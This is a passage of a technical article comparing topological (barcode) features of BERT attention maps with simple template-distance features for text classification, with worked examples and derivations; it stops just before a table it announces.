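# Whether the topology of attention maps adds anything beyond simple attention patterns

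## Attention maps, familiar head patterns and the question

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and for every text, each head produces a table of weights between tokens, called an attention map.

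Since 2021, researchers have summarised attention maps with persistent homology, a method from topology that records how the parts of a network connect. They pass the summaries to classifiers that detect machine-written text or ungrammatical sentences. But many heads follow patterns that can be described without topology, such as putting most of their weight on the previous token or on a punctuation mark. Measuring how closely a map follows such a pattern takes very little computation. This raises the question of whether the topology adds anything or only detects the same few patterns with more computation.

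### What an attention head computes

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out the computation. A head starts with one vector per token and multiplies each vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token *j* in the text. It divides the products by √*d*, where *d* is the length of the query vector, to keep them from growing too large, and then turns them into positive weights that sum to 1:

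$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

The head's output for token *i* is the weighted average of all the value vectors, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j$. Token *i* "attends to" token *j* when $\alpha_{ij}$ is large.

The attention map is the matrix of all these weights. Row *i* belongs to the token that the head is updating, column *j* to the token that supplies information, and each row sums to 1. Here is an invented map for a two-word text, with the special tokens that the model BERT adds at either end:

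| | [CLS] | birds | sing | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| birds | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| sing | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| [SEP] | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

From the second row on, most of the weight is just left of the diagonal, so this is a previous-token head. The first token has no predecessor, so its weight must go to itself or later tokens. A head that put all its weight on [SEP] would show a vertical stripe in the last column.

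Most of the relevant work on head patterns concerns BERT, a model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google. It is now a historical model, but researchers have catalogued its heads in unusual detail. The base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. For a text of 128 tokens, each head produces 16,384 weights and the whole model about 2.4 million, so anyone who wants to use the maps as data has to summarise them first. Tokens in BERT attend in both directions, whereas in GPT-style models a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the part of the map above the diagonal is zero.

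BERT's two special tokens, [CLS] and [SEP], absorb a lot of attention. Every input begins with [CLS], short for classification, and the final vector at that position feeds any classifier added on top of the model. During pre-training, this vector was used to predict whether the second of two passages really followed the first. Devlin and colleagues warn that it is not a meaningful representation of the sentence without fine-tuning, which is further training on a task of interest. [SEP] is a separator placed between two passages and at the end of the input. Neither token corresponds to a word, so heavy attention to them has no obvious linguistic reading.

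### The patterns that researchers found

Two studies from 2019 catalogued common patterns in attention heads. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran pre-trained BERT on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments of at most 128 tokens and averaged each head's attention. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five heads, in layers 1, 2, 3 and 6, put more than half on the next token. Most heads put little attention on the current token (the diagonal of the attention map).

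Special tokens and punctuation receive far more attention. Early heads attend heavily to [CLS], middle heads to [SEP], and deep heads to periods and commas. In layers 6 to 10, [SEP] receives over half of all attention, although it occurs only twice in a 128-token segment and would receive about 1/64 if the weights were even. Some heads, mostly in the lower layers, spread their attention broadly over the text and typically give no single word more than 10%.

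Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted whole maps by appearance. They used versions of BERT fine-tuned on standard language tasks and distinguished five classes:

- vertical, mainly attention to [CLS] and [SEP];
- diagonal, attention to the previous or next token;
- a mixture of vertical and diagonal;
- block, attention within each of two sentences;
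- heterogeneous, which covers everything else and varies with the input.

They labelled about 400 maps by hand, 30% of them as vertical, and trained a small image classifier on the labels. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 out of 1. The share of maps it estimated to be heterogeneous ranged from 32% on MRPC, a paraphrase task, to 61% on QQP, a set of paired questions.

*Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues, 2021), which brought persistent homology to attention maps, states that the "vast majority" of heads follow the patterns catalogued by Clark and colleagues. The 2019 figures do not support so strong a claim. Only nine of 144 heads gave more than half of their attention to a neighbouring token, and Clark and colleagues report interpretable behaviour in a subset of heads. Kovaleva and colleagues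 found that four regular classes cover between 39% and 68% of maps, depending on the task, but one of these, the block pattern, has no counterpart among the patterns that later work measures. It would be safer to say that the simple patterns account for many heads and a large part of the total attention.

Some maps contain more than a fixed pattern can express. Clark and colleagues treated each head as a simple parser whose guess was the word it attended to most, and compared it with the best rule that always picks the word *k* places away. For the direct objects of verbs, one head in layer 8 was right 86.8% of the time, against 40.0% for the rule. For determiners such as "the", another head in that layer scored 94.3%, against 51.7%. Other heads that seem to track grammar mostly attend to adjacent words. The best head for noun compounds scored 70.4%, against 70.2% for the rule. Kovaleva and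 colleagues had the same difficulty with verb–subject links, where their candidate heads had diagonal maps because the two words are often adjacent in English.

The direct-object head also shows that a simple pattern can carry linguistic information indirectly. When the current word is not a noun, and the head has no object to link to its verb, most of the attention goes to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues suggest that this is a "no-op": attention weights have to sum to 1, so the head puts them on [SEP] when its function does not apply. If they are right, the amount of attention on [SEP] in a given text partly reflects how often the function applied there. A score for the [SEP] pattern alone could then be informative about grammar, and so would not be a trivial baseline.

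### From maps to classifiers

Kushnareva and colleagues turned five of these patterns into templates: attention to the previous token, the next token, [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation. Each template is a fixed matrix of zeros and ones that marks where the attention should fall. Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2022) added a template for the current token in *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*. The distance between a map and a template gives one number for each head and text.

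Persistent homology treats the same map as a graph whose vertices are tokens and whose edges carry the attention weights. The usual way to study the shape of such a graph is to delete edges below some threshold, but the number of edges, separate pieces and loops that remain depends on the threshold chosen. Persistent homology moves the threshold through all values and records the interval over which each connected piece and each loop exists. The list of intervals is called the barcode. Neuroscientists had already applied the method to weighted networks such as the wiring of the mouse brain, as Sizemore, Phillips-Cremins and colleagues (2018) describe in *The importance of the whole*. Otter, Porter and colleagues (2015), in *A Roadmap for the Computation of Persistent Homology*, count its robustness to small changes in the data among its attractions, though they caution against the habit of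 dismissing every short bar as noise. The barcode itself requires no choice of threshold, but a classifier needs numbers rather than a list of intervals, and extracting them brings some choices back. For example, one of the numbers that Kushnareva and colleagues extract is a count of bars that begin or end beyond a set threshold.

For the sentence "There is snowing today", Cherniavskii and colleagues plot one head that attends to the next token and another that attends to [SEP]. With the weak edges removed, the graph of the next-token head is a chain and that of the [SEP] head is a star. These are among the simplest shapes a connected graph can have, so for such heads the barcode may largely duplicate the template score. Barcode features also took much longer to compute, accounting for 70% of the total computing time for all features on three collections of sentences, compared with 6% for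 template distances.

Both papers feed their features to logistic regression, a linear classifier. With 144 heads and *m* numbers per head, each text becomes a list of 144*m* numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the text is, for example, machine-written. Because the classifier cannot build complex combinations of its inputs, a good score is evidence that the features themselves are informative. However, it will miss information that only a more flexible classifier could extract.

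Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is an adequate measure when both classes are equally large, as in the detection data of Kushnareva and colleagues, where guessing gives 50%. It misleads when one class dominates. The standard English collection for acceptability is CoLA, which Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, compiled from example sentences in the linguistics literature. Of its 10,657 sentences 70.5% are acceptable, so a program that answers "acceptable" every time is 70.5% accurate and has learned nothing. For this reason Warstadt and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Write TP and TN for the correct "acceptable" and "unacceptable" answers, and FP and FN for the wrong ones. Then

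$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect classification, −1 when every answer is wrong, and 0 on average for guesses unrelated to the truth. For a program that always outputs "acceptable", the formula gives zero divided by zero. Chicco and Jurman (2020) use a limiting argument in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* to show that 0 is the sensible value in this case.

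Suppose a second program, given 1,000 sentences in CoLA's proportions, recognises 600 of the 705 acceptable sentences and 150 of the 295 unacceptable ones. Its accuracy is 75.0%, only 4.5 points above the constant answer, but its MCC is 0.38. By contrast, a linear layer on top of BERT without fine-tuning scored 69.6% on CoLA with an MCC of only 0.037. Warstadt and colleagues tested five linguistics doctoral students on 200 of the CoLA sentences, and the students' average MCC was 0.697. The two measures are still used together, for instance in *QFrCoLA* (2025), a collection of acceptability judgements for Quebec French.

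### Three questions in one

To ask whether barcodes "add anything" to templates is to ask at least three things, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

One question, about information, is whether two attention maps can have the same template scores but different barcodes. This can be settled mathematically, without experiments on language. A positive answer would be unsurprising, because half a dozen template scores cannot determine a matrix of several thousand weights. It would also imply very little. For example, the number of bars for connected pieces is always one less than the number of tokens, so a barcode reveals the exact length of the text. A normalised distance to a template need not contain that information, but tokens can be counted without topology, and the length of a sentence may have little to do with whether it is grammatical.

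Another question is whether a classifier that already has the template scores predicts better on unseen texts when it also receives the barcode features. Here, "added value" means this gain in performance. New information produces no gain if it is irrelevant to the task or if the classifier cannot use it. A gain also doesn't prove that the information was new. For example, a linear classifier can do better when given the square of a number it already has, because it cannot compute the square itself. A barcode feature might help in the same way.

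The remaining question is whether we can learn from the barcode what a head does for the model. Even a large added value would not answer this, because a pattern can be obvious in a map and make no difference to the output. Kovaleva and colleagues tested this by replacing a head's weights with a constant, so that every token received equal attention. On every task they tried, disabling some heads improved the model, by up to 1.2 points for a single head. They had also found two heads whose attention lined up with semantic roles such as buyer and seller, and disabling either one did not reduce accuracy on any task. Similarly, Clark and colleagues report that from layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention [SEP] receives hardly affect BERT's predictions.

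Clark and colleagues accept Jain and Wallace's finding that attention weights can often be altered substantially without altering a model's predictions, but they do not conclude that attention maps are uninformative. They aim to learn what the model has picked up about language, whether or not it uses that knowledge on a given task. This reply is reasonable, but claiming that a head's map reflects knowledge of language is weaker than claiming that the model uses the head. A head's map depends on the text even if later layers ignore the head's output, so a barcode computed from that map could sort texts well even if the head does nothing for the model.

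## How template distances and barcodes are computed

Two invented attention maps for a text of four tokens make it easier to compare the two kinds of feature. In both maps the first token, which stands for [CLS], puts all its weight on itself, and every later token keeps 0.2 for itself. The remaining 0.8 goes to the first token in one map, the star, and to the previous token in the other, the chain:

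$$A_{\text{star}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0.8&0.2&0&0\\0.8&0&0.2&0\\0.8&0&0&0.2\end{pmatrix}\qquad A_{\text{chain}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0.8&0.2&0&0\\0&0.8&0.2&0\\0&0&0.8&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

### Template distance

For a text of *n* tokens, the templates have ones in these positions and zeros everywhere else:

| Template | Positions marked 1 (row, column) | Number of ones |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | (*i*, *i* − 1), from the second row on | *n* − 1 |
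| Current token | (*i*, *i*) | *n* |
| Next token | (*i*, *i* + 1), up to the last row but one | *n* − 1 |
| [CLS] | (*i*, 1) | *n* |
| [SEP] | (*i*, *s*) for every separator *s* | *n* per separator |
| Punctuation | (*i*, *p*) for every comma or period *p* | *n* per mark |

Not every paper uses all six templates. *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformers' Predictions via Topological Analysis of the Attention Matrices* (Kostenok, Cherniavskii and Zaytsev, 2023) estimates how far BERT's individual predictions can be trusted. Its list of template features includes the current token but not [SEP], which receives much of BERT's attention.

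Kushnareva and colleagues measure how far a map *A* is from a template *T* with the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of a matrix. They divide by the size of the two matrices so that the result lies between 0 and 1:

$$d(A,T)=\frac{\lVert A-T\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert A\rVert^2+\lVert T\rVert^2}}$$

The distance is 0 if the map equals the template and 1 if the map has no weight at all on the marked positions. Multiplying out the square in the numerator shows what happens in between. Each term $(a_{ij}-t_{ij})^2$ equals $a_{ij}^2+t_{ij}^2-2a_{ij}t_{ij}$, and the sum of the products $a_{ij}t_{ij}$ is the total weight on the marked positions, the template mass *m*. Hence

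$$d^2=1-\frac{2m}{\lVert A\rVert^2+\lVert T\rVert^2}$$

Here $\lVert T\rVert^2$ is the number of ones in the template, and $\lVert A\rVert^2$ depends on how concentrated the attention is. It is 1 if every token spreads its weight evenly over the text, and *n* if every token puts all its weight on a single token.

Two maps with the same template mass can therefore be at different distances from the template. Suppose that each of four tokens puts 0.4 of its attention on [CLS], for a template mass of 1.6. If each token's remaining 0.6 goes to a single other position, the distance to the [CLS] template is 0.69. If the 0.6 is split evenly among the other three positions, the distance is 0.61. A classifier that uses template distances thus receives some information about how concentrated the attention is, as well as about the pattern.

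In the star and the chain, $\lVert A\rVert^2$ is 1 + 3 × (0.04 + 0.64) = 3.04, so only the masses differ:

| | Star: mass | Star: distance | Chain: mass | Chain: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 3.4 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 0.70 |
| Previous token | 0.8 | 0.86 | 2.4 | 0.45 |
| Current token | 1.6 | 0.74 | 1.6 | 0.74 |
| Next token | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two templates separate the maps easily. The chain is farther from its own template (0.45) than the star is from its own (0.18) because of the first row. The previous-token template has no ones in that row, since the first token has no predecessor, but attention weights must sum to 1 in every row. In a GPT-style model, the first token can attend only to itself, so even a perfect previous-token head is $\sqrt{1/(2n-1)}$ away from the template. This distance falls from 0.38 for four tokens to 0.06 for 128, even though the head behaves the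 same way.

Punctuation causes a similar problem. If a text has two commas, the template has two ones in every row, but each row of the attention map sums to 1, so the smallest possible distance is 0.45. With five punctuation marks the minimum is 0.78, and with none the distance is always 1. Template distances can therefore carry some information about a text's length and punctuation that doesn't depend on what the head does with the text.

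### Weighted maps or thresholded graphs

Kushnareva and colleagues introduce the distance for unweighted graphs, in which an edge is either present or absent. To get such a graph from an attention map, one keeps the weights above some threshold as ones and sets the rest to zero. If *E* is the set of edges that remain and *E′* the set of edges in the template, the template mass becomes the number of shared edges and the formula simplifies to

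$$d=\sqrt{1-\frac{2|E\cap E'|}{|E|+|E'|}}$$

The fraction is the Dice coefficient, a standard measure of overlap between two sets, so the distance is the square root of one minus that coefficient. This version depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.5, the star keeps only its four [CLS] edges, and its distance to the [CLS] template is 0. At 0.1, it also keeps the three edges from later tokens to themselves, and the distance rises to 0.52. The weighted map gave a distance of 0.18.

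It therefore matters which version the published results use, and the papers describe the distance differently. Kushnareva and colleagues define it using 0/1 matrices and mention that the threshold at which a pattern appears measures its "intensity". *Can BERT eat RuCoLA?* (Proskurina, Piontkovskaya and Artemova, 2023), a study of acceptability in Russian and English, uses tda4atd, the public code from Kushnareva and colleagues' 2021 paper. It describes thresholding when it defines its graph counts, but gives the template distance as the distance between "attention matrices" and pattern matrices. Kostenok and colleagues also subtract the pattern from the attention matrix itself.

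The repository's organisation fits this second description. According to Kushnareva and colleagues' guide to the code, one notebook computes the features that need thresholds, and another computes both the barcodes and the template distances. Barcodes need the full weights, so the template distances probably use weighted maps too, though the division into notebooks does not prove it. Cherniavskii and colleagues refer readers to the same repository for their features, so both main papers probably compute template distances the same way.

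### From an attention map to the H0 barcode

An attention map is directed, so the weight from token *i* to token *j* generally differs from the weight from *j* to *i*. The barcode requires one number per pair of tokens, and the usual choice is the larger of the two weights. Kushnareva and colleagues keep an undirected edge whenever the weight in either direction passes the threshold, which is the same as comparing the larger weight with the threshold.

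The next step turns strong links into short distances by replacing each weight *w* with 1 − *w*. *Computing topological features of a graph/point cloud*, a demonstration page for related work on the speech model HuBERT, writes both steps as one formula:

$$D=1-\max(A,A^{\top})$$

where $A^{\top}$ is the map with rows and columns exchanged. Weights on the diagonal play no part from here on, because joining a token to itself does not connect anything.

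The computation starts with *n* tokens and no edges, so each token is its own connected component. As a distance threshold rises from 0 to 1, each edge enters when the threshold reaches its distance, so the strongest links enter first. When an edge joins two separate components, one of them ends, and the barcode gains a bar from 0 to that edge's distance. An edge between tokens that are already connected doesn't change the number of components. After *n* − 1 mergers, one component is left. It never ends, and summaries normally omit its infinite bar. The finite bars make up the H0 barcode.

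The invented map for "birds sing" in the previous section illustrates the procedure with unequal weights. Taking the larger of the two weights for each pair of tokens gives 0.80 for [CLS] and "birds", 0.80 for "sing" and [SEP], 0.75 for "birds" and "sing", and 0.10 for the other three pairs. At distance 0.20, the two strongest edges enter and produce two components of two tokens each. At 0.25, the edge between "birds" and "sing" joins these components. The H0 bars are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.25, and the three weak edges contribute nothing.

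Computer scientists know this procedure as Kruskal's algorithm for spanning trees, as *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) points out. The algorithm goes through the edges from strongest to weakest and keeps each edge that joins two separate parts. The edges it keeps form the maximum spanning tree, the heaviest set of edges that connects all tokens without a loop. Every H0 bar is one minus the weight of an edge in this tree. If *M* is the total weight of the tree, the lengths of the finite bars add up to

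$$\text{H0 sum}=(n-1)-M$$

For "birds sing" the sum is 3 − 2.35 = 0.65. Kushnareva and colleagues, whose texts have up to 128 tokens, give the sum as 128 − *M*, although 128 tokens have only 127 finite bars. Their formula would be right if the infinite bar counted as a bar of length 1. For texts of equal length, counting it adds the same constant to every sum, so it makes no difference to a classifier.

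The tree's edges run from the first token to each of the others in the star, and from each token to the next in the chain. Both maps have the H0 bars 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 because all six edges have weight 0.8 and the barcode records the weights in the tree but not which tokens they connect.

A short H0 bar comes from a heavy edge in the spanning tree, so it should be read as a strong link between two tokens or groups of tokens. The longest H0 bar marks the weakest link needed to hold the graph together. Kushnareva and colleagues, however, follow a common rule of thumb in topology and associate long bars with stable processes and short bars with noise.

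### What the treatment of direction changes

Taking the larger weight is a convention, and *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability* (AlMarri, 2026) averages the two weights instead. With the average, two tokens that attend to each other with weight 0.4 have the same link as two tokens with a weight of 0.8 in one direction and 0 in the other. Taking the maximum makes the one-way link twice as strong as the mutual one. All links in the star and the chain run one way, so averaging halves them and lengthens the three bars from 0.2 to 0.6.

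The choice between maximum and average matters less for GPT-style models. One of the two attention directions is always zero, so the average is half the maximum for every pair of tokens. Both constructions therefore select the same spanning tree, and a bar of length *b* under the maximum has length (1 + *b*)/2 under the average.

AlMarri proves that averaging completely hides one kind of directional structure. In his example, three tokens each start by giving 1/3 of their attention to every token. Then token 1 moves a small amount ε from token 3 to token 2, token 2 moves the same amount from token 1 to token 3, and token 3 moves it from token 2 to token 1. Attention now circulates around the three tokens, but the average for each pair is still 1/3, so the bars stay at 2/3. Taking the maximum instead would shorten the bars to 2/3 − ε, but circulation in the opposite direction would shorten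 them by the same amount. Neither method keeps the direction of a link, which is also why the barcode cannot distinguish attention to the previous token from attention to the next.

### Loops and H1 bars

An edge between two tokens that are already connected by a path creates a loop, which the H1 barcode records. In a plain graph the loop never ends, because edges are added but never removed. The usual software, including the Ripser++ program that Kushnareva and colleagues use, instead works with the clique complex, which fills in a triangle once all three of its edges are present and a larger group of tokens once every pair in the group is linked. In this complex, a loop ends when filled triangles cover it.

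A ring of four tokens has an H1 bar, unlike the star and the chain. In this example, each token gives 0.45 of its attention to each of its two neighbours and 0.05 each to itself and the token opposite. The four ring edges enter at distance 0.55. Three of them connect the tokens and give three H0 bars, and the fourth closes a loop. At 0.95 the two diagonals enter, all the triangles fill in, and the loop disappears. The H1 barcode therefore has one bar, from 0.55 to 0.95.

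Three tokens that all link to each other create no lasting H1 bar, because the triangle fills in as soon as its last edge is added. An H1 bar requires a ring of at least four tokens whose shortcuts are weaker than the links around the ring. The H0 barcode is the same in the plain graph and in the clique complex, because filling in triangles doesn't connect any tokens that were separate.

### Turning a barcode into numbers

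The number of bars varies with text length, but a classifier takes a fixed number of inputs. Kushnareva and colleagues summarise each barcode by the sum, mean and variance of the bar lengths, the number of bars, the number that begin or end beyond a chosen threshold, the start and end of the longest finite bar, and the entropy.

For H0, some of these features carry little or no information. All H0 bars start at 0, so the start of the longest one is always 0. The number of finite bars depends only on the number of tokens. If all texts have the same number of tokens, the sum of the bar lengths is a fixed multiple of their mean, so a linear classifier gains nothing from having both.

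AlMarri notes that when sentences differ in length, the H0 sum and H0 mean together determine the number of tokens, *n* = 1 + (H0 sum)/(H0 mean). He adds that a linear classifier does not necessarily use this, because it cannot divide one feature by another. The sum alone can still follow length closely. If a head spreads its attention evenly, every H0 bar has length 1 − 1/*n* and the sum is (*n* − 1)²/*n*. AlMarri's training sentences have between 4 and 47 tokens. Over that range, the sum for such a head rises from 2.25 to about 45, even though the head's behaviour does not change, while the mean rises only from 0.75 to 0.98.

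The barcode entropy measures how evenly the total length is divided among the bars. If bar *i* has length $\ell_i$ and all bars together have length *L*, then

$$\text{entropy}=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\ell_i}{L}$$

The entropy reaches its maximum, log(*n* − 1), when all *n* − 1 bars are equal. The star and the chain both have an entropy of log 3, about 1.10, and "birds sing", whose bars are slightly unequal, has 1.09. Multiplying all bars by the same factor does not change the entropy. Two heads whose spanning trees have three edges each, all of weight 0.8 in one and 0.1 in the other, therefore have the same entropy, though the first head links its tokens far more strongly.

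AlMarri adds quantiles, which describe the distribution of bar lengths in more detail. He uses ten numbers per head: the mean, the standard deviation, five quantiles, the maximum, the sum and the entropy. For BERT's 144 heads that makes 1,440 features. He compares them with four simple statistics per head that require no graph:

- the average entropy of the rows, which is high when tokens spread their attention widely;
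- the average weight on the diagonal;
- the average of the largest weight in each row;
- the average absolute difference between the two directions of each pair.

The second of these is the template mass for the current token, divided by *n*. The last measures direction, which the symmetrised graph loses.

Kostenok and colleagues extract 14 barcode features and 5 template features per head. They also compare two heads on the same text using cross-barcodes, a method that Barannikov and colleagues published in 2021. A cross-barcode records components and loops that, at a given threshold, are present in one graph but not yet in the other. They use its total length as the feature. Template distances have no direct counterpart to cross-barcodes because each distance describes only one map.

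### Threshold counts

The remaining features come from graphs at a few fixed thresholds. Kushnareva and colleagues call them "topological features", but only some of them are topological in the strict sense. An edge stays in the graph if its attention weight is at least the threshold *t*. The Betti numbers β₀ and β₁ count the connected components and independent loops of the undirected graph. The other features count the edges, simple cycles and strongly connected components of the directed graph. A simple cycle follows the arrows back to its starting token without visiting any other token twice. Two tokens are in the same strongly connected component if each can be reached from the other by following the arrows.

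The directed counts suit BERT better than GPT-style models. In a GPT-style model, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the graph has no directed cycles except edges from a token to itself. Every token is therefore its own strongly connected component at every threshold.

A single H0 barcode determines the number of components at all thresholds. At weight threshold *t*, the edges with distance up to 1 − *t* are present, and every bar longer than that belongs to a merger that has not happened yet. So

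$$\beta_0(t)=1+\#\{\text{finite H0 bars longer than }1-t\}$$

For "birds sing" this gives one component up to *t* = 0.75, two from there to 0.80, and four above 0.80. Kushnareva and colleagues state the opposite rule, counting the bars of length at most 1 − *t*. That must be a slip, because at distance 0, where all four tokens are still separate, their rule would give no components.

Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya (2022), in *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need*, point out that the Betti numbers at all thresholds are enough to recover the barcode of a plain weighted graph. But their experiments count components at only six thresholds. These counts are a coarse histogram of the H0 barcode, giving the number of spanning-tree edges in each of seven weight ranges without the edges' exact weights.

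A linear classifier may do nearly as well with the number of components, β₀, at many thresholds as with the H0 sum, which is the total length of the H0 bars. Each bar of length *b* adds one component over a stretch of length *b* on the threshold scale, so the H0 sum equals the area under the curve of β₀ − 1 as the threshold runs from 0 to 1. A linear classifier can approximate this area by adding up the component counts at evenly spaced thresholds. A gain from the H0 sum is therefore most convincing when the classifier already has those counts as inputs.

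The loop count is different, because the H0 barcode alone does not determine it. In a graph with |*E*| undirected edges and no edges from tokens to themselves,

$$\beta_1=|E|-n+\beta_0$$

Once the number of components is known, the loop count adds only the number of edges, which can be found without any topology by counting the pairs whose larger weight exceeds *t*. The graph's β₁ also differs from the number of H1 bars in the clique complex. In the ring of four tokens, once the diagonals are added, the plain graph has 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 loops and the clique complex has none.

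Proskurina and colleagues add the average number of edges per token in the thresholded graph and two new features of its undirected version, chordality and the matching number. Chordality is whether every cycle of four or more tokens has an edge between two tokens that are not neighbours on the cycle. The matching number is the largest number of edges one can choose without using any token twice. Proskurina and colleagues hope it reflects how the segments of a sentence pair up.

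The matching number separates the star from the chain without any template, because it depends on how the edges are arranged, which neither Betti number measures. At any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8, both maps have three undirected edges, one component and no loops, and both are chordal. But all edges of the star share the first token, so its matching number is 1. The chain's first and last edges share no token, so its matching number is 2.

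*What are you sinking?* (2025) studies attention sinks, tokens that attract much of the attention regardless of the text. It measures "star-likeness", how close a graph is to an ideal star, at seven thresholds from 0.001 to 0.2. It also computes barcodes based on one minus the attention weights. The H0 barcode is the same for a star and a chain with the same edge weights, so identifying the star requires a separate measure such as star-likeness.

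### What the features cost

BERT computes its attention maps anyway, which takes on the order of *n*²*d* + *nd*² operations per head according to Kushnareva and colleagues, where *d* is the length of the token vectors. Computing a template distance takes one pass over the *n*² weights to find $\lVert A\rVert^2$, which all templates can share, and then uses only the weights at the marked positions. For a text of 128 tokens, the mass on [CLS] is the sum of 128 of the 16,384 weights.

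The H0 barcode doesn't take much more computation than template distances. Kushnareva and colleagues describe the computation as proportional to the number of edges, as it is for template distances and most of the threshold counts. AlMarri computes the barcode with Prim's algorithm, which grows the spanning tree one token at a time. The version for dense graphs takes a number of steps proportional to *n*².

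Finding loops takes more computation, because the H1 barcode of the clique complex depends on when triangles fill in, and a text of 128 tokens has 341,376 triangles but only 8,128 pairs of tokens. The standard algorithm arranges edges and triangles in a large matrix and simplifies it column by column. In the worst case its running time grows with the cube of the matrix size, although in practice it is often close to linear. Counting simple directed cycles can take even longer. Ten tokens that all have edges to each other in both directions form more than 1.1 million such cycles. A high threshold *t* limits the number of cycles, because a row of attention weights sums to 1 and so can contain at most 1/*t* weights of size *t* or more.

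Kushnareva and colleagues report that leaving out the cycle counts and the H1 features speeds up the computation considerably and costs little in performance.

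## When a barcode reduces to a template score and when it cannot

For a head that sends most of its attention to a single token, the number of tokens and the template mass are enough to calculate the H0 sum, without building a graph. Kushnareva and colleagues express the H0 sum through the maximum spanning tree and remark that common attention patterns look like stars and chains. Neither they nor Cherniavskii and colleagues relate the H0 sum to the template features, so the derivations below are new unless a source is given.

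### Heads that attend to one token

Suppose that every token after the first puts more than half of its weight on token 1. Take two other tokens, *i* and *j*. Each has less than half of its weight left for everything except token 1, so $a_{ij}$ and $a_{ji}$ are both below 1/2, and so is the link between the two tokens, which is the larger of these weights. Every link to token 1 is above 1/2. Kruskal's algorithm therefore takes all *n* − 1 links to token 1 before it reaches any other. Those links already connect all the tokens. The maximum spanning tree is therefore the star around token 1, and

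$$\text{H0 sum}=(n-1)-\sum_{i=2}^{n}\max(a_{i1},a_{1i})$$

The weight $a_{1i}$ matters only if it is larger than $a_{i1}$, which is itself above 1/2. Row 1 sums to 1, so this can happen for at most one token, *k*. Let *m* be the [CLS] template mass, which includes the weight $a_{11}$ that token 1 puts on itself. Then

$$\text{H0 sum}=(n-1)-(m-a_{11})-e$$

where *e* is $a_{1k}-a_{k1}$ if there is such a token and 0 otherwise, and is always below 1/2. In a GPT-style model the first token can attend only to itself, so $a_{11}=1$, $e=0$ and the H0 sum is simply *n* − *m*. For the four-token star of the previous section this gives 4 − 3.4 = 0.6, the total length of its three bars of 0.2.

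The same argument works for [SEP] or any other single token, with that token's row and column in place of row and column 1. It can fail when a text has two separators, because a head that divides its attention evenly between them has a high [SEP] template mass even though neither separator receives more than half of any token's attention.

The H1 barcode of such a head is empty. Up to distance 1/2, the graph contains only links to token 1, which cannot form a loop. At that distance every token is linked to token 1, so any later link between two other tokens completes a triangle with token 1, which the clique complex fills immediately. Topologists call a complex of this kind a cone. Bauer (2021) notes in *Ripser* that the homology stays trivial once one point is linked to all the others. The program described in that paper, which Ripser++ adapts for graphics processors, stops at that distance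 by default.

Bauer's remark also applies to weaker attention sinks. If every token's link to the first token is at least 0.3, all loops end by distance 0.7, whatever the rest of the map looks like. Such a head can still have high loop counts at fixed thresholds, because those counts ignore triangles.

The star can be a maximum spanning tree even when tokens put less than half their attention on token 1. It is one whenever each token's link to token 1 is at least as strong as its link to any other token. In a GPT-style model, for example, this holds if every later token puts 0.3 of its attention on token 1 and at most 0.3 on any other token except itself.

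Template masses still limit the H0 sum when no such condition holds. The star and the chain are both spanning trees, so the maximum spanning tree weighs at least as much as either. The H0 sum is therefore at most (*n* − 1) minus the off-diagonal [CLS] mass or the previous-token mass, whichever is larger. Each edge of the tree takes its weight from a different off-diagonal entry of the map, so the tree cannot weigh more than the sum of those entries, and the H0 sum is at least the current-token mass minus 1. In the four-token star, the upper limit from the [CLS] mass and the lower limit both equal 0.6.

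Averaging the two directions, as AlMarri does, requires a stricter condition in BERT. A token that puts 0.6 of its attention on [CLS] and receives none back has an averaged link to [CLS] of only 0.3, while two tokens that put 0.4 on each other have a link of 0.4. If every token puts more than two-thirds of its attention on [CLS], the star is again the maximum spanning tree, and the H0 sum is (*n* − 1) − (*m* + 1)/2 + $a_{11}$.

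A similar reduction holds for the score in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, which is meant to detect answers that the prompt does not support. The score is computed by setting all distances within the prompt to zero and adding up the remaining H0 bars. The paper proves that this total is the length of the shortest forest that attaches the response tokens to the prompt. If every response token puts more than half of its weight on the prompt's first token, each attaches to that token. The score per response token is then one minus the average of those weights.

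### From template mass to template distance

The published classifiers use template distances, which also depend on how concentrated the attention is. The table shows how much this matters for a long text in which every token puts the same share *p* of its weight on [CLS]. The rest either stays on the token itself or spreads evenly over the text.
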